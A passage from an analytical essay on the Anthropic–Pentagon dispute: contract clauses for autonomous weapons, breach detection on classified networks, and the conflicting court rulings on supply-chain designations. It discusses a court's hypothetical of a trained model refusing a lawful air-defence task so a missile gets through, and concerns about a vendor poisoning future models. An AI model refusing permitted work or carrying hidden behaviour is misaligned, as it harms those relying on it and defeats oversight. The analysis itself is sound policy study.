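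Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions obviously applied. Capturing one foreign leader is not mass surveillance of Americans, and there is no public evidence that Claude chose and attacked targets during the raid. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the exceptions were badly worded. But it shows that a vendor's question can alarm a customer who does not know what the vendor will do with the answer.

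A short clause could have reduced that alarm:

> The vendor may ask the department's named contact how the department has used the model. The department may decline to answer. A question does not suspend or narrow any permission in this contract.

The vendor might learn nothing, but it could ask without seeming to threaten the next operation. The clause should also appear in the prime contractor's agreement with the vendor, because Anthropic put its question to Palantir.

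In August, Joel Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. His argument fits the missile exchange better than the January raid, because in the raid the military used Claude before the question came up.

### Drafting for the unexpected

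The parties cannot list every future event, but they can agree on some exceptions and a procedure for handling other events. Six mechanisms are available, and most contracts would need more than one.

A contract can list exceptions, such as exempting missile defence from a ban on autonomous weapons. A listed exception applies immediately, without a phone call for permission, but it covers only the dangers the drafters thought of. Even a familiar term can be unclear, since "missile defence" might mean shooting down a missile in flight or bombing its launcher beforehand. Adding "and similar uses", as Anthropic's spokesman did when he described the company's drafts, makes the list more flexible but reopens the dispute over who decides what is similar.

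A contract could approve types of missions in advance. Anthropic's usage policy for the department's platform partners already worked partly this way. As of January 2026, it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Advance approval lets planners know what is allowed before an operation begins, but a mission can change after it starts, and some missions fit several categories. A raid to seize a foreign leader might count as intelligence support, a special operation or an arrest.

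The vendor could keep a named contact with a security clearance on call, who must answer within, say, 30 minutes. In 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A ship under attack cannot wait for that kind of help the way a public health agency often can. The contact may also know too little about the operation to give a sensible answer, and the department would object that a company employee was approving military action.

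An emergency override could let a commander set the ban aside and explain the decision in a later review. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can similarly authorise an emergency wiretap before a judge approves it, but must apply to the court within seven days. Later review offers less protection for military decisions because a strike cannot be undone, while a wrongly authorised wiretap can at least be switched off. Commanders may also come to call ordinary pressure an emergency. The review will discourage this only if the reviewer can see classified evidence and a finding of misuse has consequences, such as suspending the override.

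The parties should decide whether an unanswered request counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as approval, the department can obtain it by sending a request at three in the morning with a ten-minute deadline. If it counts as refusal, a broken phone line can block a lawful defence. The default could depend on the target, allowing fire at an incoming drone but not at a person.

The parties could renegotiate every six months to add exceptions and remove any that commanders had abused. This would not help during the emergency that exposes a gap, and it would give the stronger party a regular chance to reopen the whole contract. The Anthropic dispute grew out of talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The contract could limit each meeting to situations that had come up since the last one and keep the existing terms in force if the parties failed to agree.

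### Three scenarios

A ban with an emergency exception might combine several of these devices:

> The department will not use the model to select and attack a target unless a person has approved that target. The commander on the scene may suspend this rule, without contacting the vendor, while missiles or drones are attacking a place or vessel with people in it and nobody has time to approve each shot. During the suspension the system may fire only at the incoming missiles or drones. The suspension ends after 30 minutes unless the commander renews it. The department will report each suspension to an agreed reviewer within 72 hours.

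The clause's first sentence alone would be an absolute ban. A legal-compliance clause would replace the whole text with permission for any lawful use. The three clauses can be compared in three invented situations.

A ship's radar detects a missile that will hit in 90 seconds. The crew needs 20 seconds to identify it, and the ship must launch its interceptor at least 30 seconds before impact, which leaves 40 seconds for a decision.

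The air force sends a swarm of 40 drones to destroy mobile missile launchers in a valley. The model runs on the drones, and an operator approves each target by radio. After the operator has approved six launchers, the enemy jams the link. The drones then find nine more vehicles that look like launchers.

A logistics officer asks an AI planning tool where an enemy might be storing fuel. The tool marks a warehouse as a "possible fuel store" because trucks visit it often. Three days later, targeting staff copy the entry into a database that has no field for "possible", and an officer approves a strike on the warehouse.

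| Situation | Legal-compliance clause | Absolute ban | Ban with emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile** | The commander, under department orders, can let the system fire within seconds. Risk: it shoots down an airliner that nobody checked. | An operator approves each shot within 40 seconds. Risk: too many missiles arrive at once. | The commander suspends the ban within seconds. Risk: the software mistakes an airliner for a missile. |
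| **Drone swarm** | Commanders decide before launch, and the drones then choose targets within seconds. Risk: they hit a farm truck and nobody can call them back. | The operator's earlier approvals decide, so the drones attack only the six. Risk: the other launchers survive and fire on a city. | The result and the risk are the same as under the absolute ban, because the launchers are not incoming missiles. |
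| **Planning tool** | A targeting officer decides over hours or days. Risk: the strike rests on a guess. | The same officer decides at the same speed, with the same risk, because a person approved the target. | The exception makes no difference, because there is no emergency. |

The absolute ban is less of an obstacle to missile defense than the Pentagon's hypothetical suggests, because forty seconds is enough for an operator to approve one interception. If each approval takes five seconds, the operator can approve eight. A salvo of twelve missiles would leave four interceptions without approval, and the crew would have to choose between breaching the contract and letting the ship be hit. Most crews would presumably fire. If commanders expect to break the contract in a crisis, they may also take it less seriously at other times, which is a good reason to write the exception in advance.

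The exception allows the system to fire only at incoming missiles or drones, but during a fast attack the commander may rely on the software to identify an object as a missile. If the software mislabels an airliner as a missile, that one mistake both triggers the exception and selects the target. The contract could require a second sensor, independent of the software, to confirm that the object is not a civilian aircraft.

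For the swarm, advance approval would work better than extending the self-defence exception to launchers that are "about to fire". Before launch, the commander could approve attacks on one type of launcher in that valley for the next two hours, and the contract could permit this as a listed mission type. The commander would accept the risk of hitting a farm truck to reduce the risk to the city. Extending the exception would require the drones to judge what the launchers were about to do, and would let them search for and attack targets under a provision meant for self-defence.

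Even the six approved targets could become unsafe to strike. If a bus stops beside a launcher after the link fails, the operator cannot withdraw the approval. Letting approvals expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, would limit that danger, but some launchers would escape.

A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover the planning tool. A vendor could try to cover it by barring any use that contributes to a strike, but the logistics officer asking about fuel could not know that someone else would later use the answer to choose a target. To be safe, officers would also have to stop using the model for roads, weather and supplies.

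The earlier redraft for fixed sites might not help either. It applies when the department uses the model to find or recommend a site "as a target", and the logistics officer was not looking for targets. A better rule would apply when the information reaches the targeting staff:

> If the department relies on the model's output as evidence for an attack, whatever the output's original purpose, it will keep any statement of uncertainty attached to that output. A person will confirm the information from a source other than the model before anyone approves the attack.

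There is usually time to do this, because the strike comes days after the model's answer. But once someone has retyped "fuel store" into another database, the officer who approves the strike may not realise that a model suggested it.

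## Detecting a breach, and the remedies on each side

A vendor can enforce a legal-compliance clause or a specific guarantee only if it learns of a breach and has a remedy that the department cannot ignore. The department could break either one in secret. If an officer approving a strike may not know that a model suggested the target, the company that built the model is even less likely to know.

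### What a vendor can see

How much a vendor can see of military use depends mostly on who runs the model. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that records them cannot block anything. Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

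Lin's account conflicts with thezvi's, in which Anthropic's classifiers could block requests and its engineers could monitor queries. Lin's is better evidence. It rests on sworn declarations from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down its access, but the government had strong reason to challenge those declarations and did not.

According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the American military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab. A chief executive who cannot find this out about one of the most widely reported strikes of the war is unlikely to learn whether the tools were used in a secret strike.

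OpenAI may see more, because it says it runs its models in the cloud and controls the classifiers around them. But its published excerpt does not specify who may read the logs or whether an alert can leave the classified network. An OpenAI engineer with a clearance might see an alert at a military headquarters but be unable to describe it to the company's lawyers because they lack clearance for that operation. The logs may also omit the most important fact, which is how the model's output is used. A request to rank ten trucks looks the same whether an officer reviews the list or a program fires at the first truck on it.

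A vendor can also ask a business partner what happened, but the government can hold the question against it. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question about the January raid as one reason the company had become a security risk.

### What a vendor can do about a breach

Suppose a contract requires a person to approve every target, and a vendor hears that one drone unit has stopped doing this.

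The vendor might already have trained the model to refuse to pick targets without approval, which works even on a network the vendor cannot see. However, the model receives only the information that users and connected software provide, so the unit could configure its system to report that someone had approved each target even when no one had.

A vendor can suspend the service only if it has a way to switch it off. Anthropic has none once the department has installed a model, though a cloud vendor may. NSPM-11 also requires government approval before a vendor disables a model that troops depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A suspension could endanger troops who had nothing to do with the breach.

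Ending the agreement does not remove a model that the department already has. A vendor in Anthropic's position has more leverage over the next model, because an installed Claude model cannot be updated and the department has to replace it with a new one. Refusing to supply the replacement would hurt the department if rival models were much worse, but that is less likely now that it has several suppliers. Leaving may not be entirely the vendor's choice. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier, but President Trump ordered a six-month phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful.

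The vendor could also sue for breach of contract. Companies generally bring such claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually cannot order an agency to stop doing something. If the department has paid the vendor in full, the vendor would struggle to show a financial loss. The real harm is to the people the drones hit, who are not parties to the contract.

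Secrecy could end the case before a judge decided who was right. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that the Navy had withheld stealth technology they needed to build an aircraft. The Supreme Court held that trying that defence would expose state secrets, so it left both sides where they stood when the companies sued. They kept what the Navy had already paid them, and neither side could recover more. Such a result would not help a vendor that wanted the department to keep a promise.

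In its two lawsuits, Anthropic challenges the government's penalties and does not accuse the department of breaking a usage limit, so the cases do not test any of this.

If a court did hear the case, a specific guarantee would be easier to enforce than a legal-compliance clause. The vendor would need to show only that nobody approved the target, and a log might prove that. Under a legal-compliance clause, the vendor might have to show that the expected civilian harm was excessive, which would require access to the intelligence and reasoning behind the commander's decision.

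The parties could give the job of checking to someone who already has access:

> Every six months, the department will ask its inspector general to compare the model's logs and risk scores with the limits in this contract. The department will tell the vendor and the congressional defence committees whether it has complied with each limit, without describing any operation. If it has broken any limit, the vendor may withhold new models until the department corrects the problem.

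This would use Claude Gov's risk scores without showing Anthropic any prompts. But the inspector general works within the department and the president can remove him, as Trump did with the previous one in January 2025. An auditor who answered to Congress would be more independent, but the department would be less willing to show them its operations.

### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

Outsiders cannot observe military use either, so they must start with the contracts. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on a document it had obtained through its Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test and refine these models for the department. The document did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

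The document was a version of the third amendment to OpenAI's July 2025 agreement. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February 2026, shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of that amendment. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, said the document might be a draft, but he was not sure. He promised a full account of the mistake and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

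OpenAI said it had rejected the language in an early draft and had "never agreed" to it. The department said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The department's denial is narrower, because it would also be true if the 6 February amendment had contained the phrase and the parties had later replaced it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. A flat denial would also be risky if the company expected the signed text to contradict it. But outsiders cannot confirm the denial without that text. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about testing and refining the models, and the government blacked out everything under it.

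Even if OpenAI had agreed to the phrase, this would not prove that it had given up its red lines. If one request in 10,000 asked for a prohibited use, a model could refuse every such request and still have a refusal rate of 0.01%. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", which is a reasonable worry.

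Outsiders can verify little, as this episode shows. They could not establish which document the parties had signed, even though there was a court case and they could ask the government's own lawyer. The releases also do not show how common oversight terms are. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the documents it had from Google and xAI, but these did not include those companies' agreements for classified networks. Even complete, unredacted contracts would not show whether the department kept its promises.

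### The government's remedies against a vendor

When a vendor refuses the department's terms, the department can end the contract, let it expire or buy from someone else. Hegseth threatened to go further on 24 February 2026, when he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government require companies to fill defence orders.

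Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. But they are not strictly incompatible, because a supplier that the department cannot easily replace can do more damage if it becomes unreliable.

Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, over an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this boycott.

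The formal designation followed on 3 March and covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Hegseth relied on two statutes. A challenge under the second must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
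|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
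| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway.

The main evidence came from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote, in the four-page memorandum that was the government's whole justification, that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The penalties came a day after Amodei publicly rejected the department's terms.

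The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. The 24 February ultimatum gives this argument some support, because Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop talking to the press. But Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." This suggests that Michael did not think Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

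Lin also found that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to reply. She thought a reply would have made a difference, because Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained that it had no means of doing so.

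The designation also failed under § 3252. Lin read the statute as a defence against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, not against a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress why less intrusive measures would not work, but he did not do so in his letters. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

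The government's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of future versions, and by the summer the government said it feared Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that the department tests each new Claude model before installing it.

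The judge struck down the designation and barred the government from enforcing it or Hegseth's boycott. According to MeriTalk, she also ruled against eight other agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The department could still lawfully stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

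The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

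Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. MeriTalk reported that they found "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. Anthropic had built restrictions into the model that had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. In the majority's view, the dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure how the model would perform. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

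Suppose an air-defence battery uses Claude to decide which incoming missiles to intercept first. Anthropic has trained the model not to choose targets without a person's approval, and the model treats the crew's request as forbidden. It refuses and a missile gets through, which could happen without anyone at Anthropic intending harm.

This concern is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means. She was describing models the department had already installed, while the majority was concerned with what Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. Testing would probably reveal a frequent refusal but could miss one that occurred only under unusual conditions, such as an attack unlike any in the tests.

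The example is less convincing as a description of what Anthropic wanted, because the company says every draft of its contract allowed missile defence. The refusals the majority cited may also be weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. If they were the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they came from the commercial version of Claude.

The majority rejected both constitutional claims that Lin accepted. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process.

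Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress passed the 2018 act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and similar threats, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Henderson's reading fits words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", while the majority's has more support in "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". But a refusal that a vendor disclosed before the sale is a strange example of manipulation, because the buyer knows what it is getting. Henderson therefore has the better argument about disclosed refusals. The majority's concern is stronger where the vendor cannot say exactly when its model will refuse.

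### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on separate designations, and neither court's decision binds the other. Lin's order removes the § 3252 designation, the boycott and several agencies' bans, but leaves the § 4713 designation in place. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and commercial customers.

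The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin had to ask whether Anthropic could be "an adversary", which the 2018 act does not require. The courts also reached opposite conclusions on free speech and due process. The difference between the statutes does not explain that disagreement, since both judgments concern the same negotiations and the same week of official action.

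The split has confused contractors. After Lin's ruling, a law firm wrote on Mondaq that contractors no longer had to cut ties with Anthropic to do business with the department. That was too broad, because the other designation was still in effect. Contractors could already use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

Some uses are harder to classify. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. That statement was about the designation that Lin struck down, so contractors cannot assume it also applies to the surviving one.

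### Later proceedings and the removal of Claude

In October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit. Constantin reported that Anthropic argued the majority had let the department act without any process beforehand and despite plain evidence of retaliation. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment would need its own appeal, normally within 60 days, and neither MeriTalk's report on the September decision nor Constantin's in October mentions one. If the appeals court that covers California agreed with Lin, two federal appeals courts would disagree about the same events, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the case.

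Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete, and the department and its contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the work on Palantir's Maven had moved months earlier. Constantin's mid-October article still gave only the September estimate, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

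Michael also said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had reasons to praise the replacements, but if his figures are roughly right, the department moved most of its classified work to other suppliers within seven months, which it could have done without designating anyone. This weakens the claim that the designation was necessary for the department's own systems. It is less relevant to the department's worry that contractors might have kept using Claude in products they sold to it.

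### What the rulings mean for a vendor's limits

The D.C. Circuit is the only appeals court that reviews designations under the 2018 act, so its reading of the act matters to every AI vendor. Lin's decision does not bind other judges. Unless a higher court intervenes, a vendor has to plan around the September ruling.

That ruling makes it riskier for vendors to train limits into a model. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to turn contract terms into refusals, which other vendors can also do. OpenAI also has classifiers that can block requests. The department accepted OpenAI's safeguards when it signed, so it has less reason to call them a threat. But in a dispute with OpenAI, it could describe them much as it described Anthropic's.

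If a limit exists only in the contract, and the model is not trained to refuse, the department has less reason to fear that the system will fail in combat. But on a classified network, the vendor may never learn that the department has broken the limit. A trained refusal does not depend on the vendor finding out, so it is more useful as a safeguard but more worrying to a commander.

Staying quiet might not protect a vendor either. Lin's First Amendment ruling protects public criticism, so a vendor that refused a term privately would have a weaker claim under it. The vendor could still argue that the designation did not fit the statute or that the vendor had no chance to respond, but the D.C. Circuit rejected versions of both arguments.

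A vendor can reduce the risk by making refusals predictable:

> Before delivery, the vendor will list the military tasks it has trained the model to refuse and give the department its test results for each. The vendor will not add a refusal to a model the department has accepted. The department may use another supplier's model for any listed task.

With such a list, the department could avoid equipping an air-defence battery with a model that might refuse to engage. The list could not be complete, because models sometimes refuse requests that their developers meant to allow. The list also would not help if the secretary objected to the limits themselves and the courts deferred to his view of the risk. Congress could deal with that by amending the 2018 act so that a limit disclosed before the sale does not, by itself, count as a supply-chain risk.
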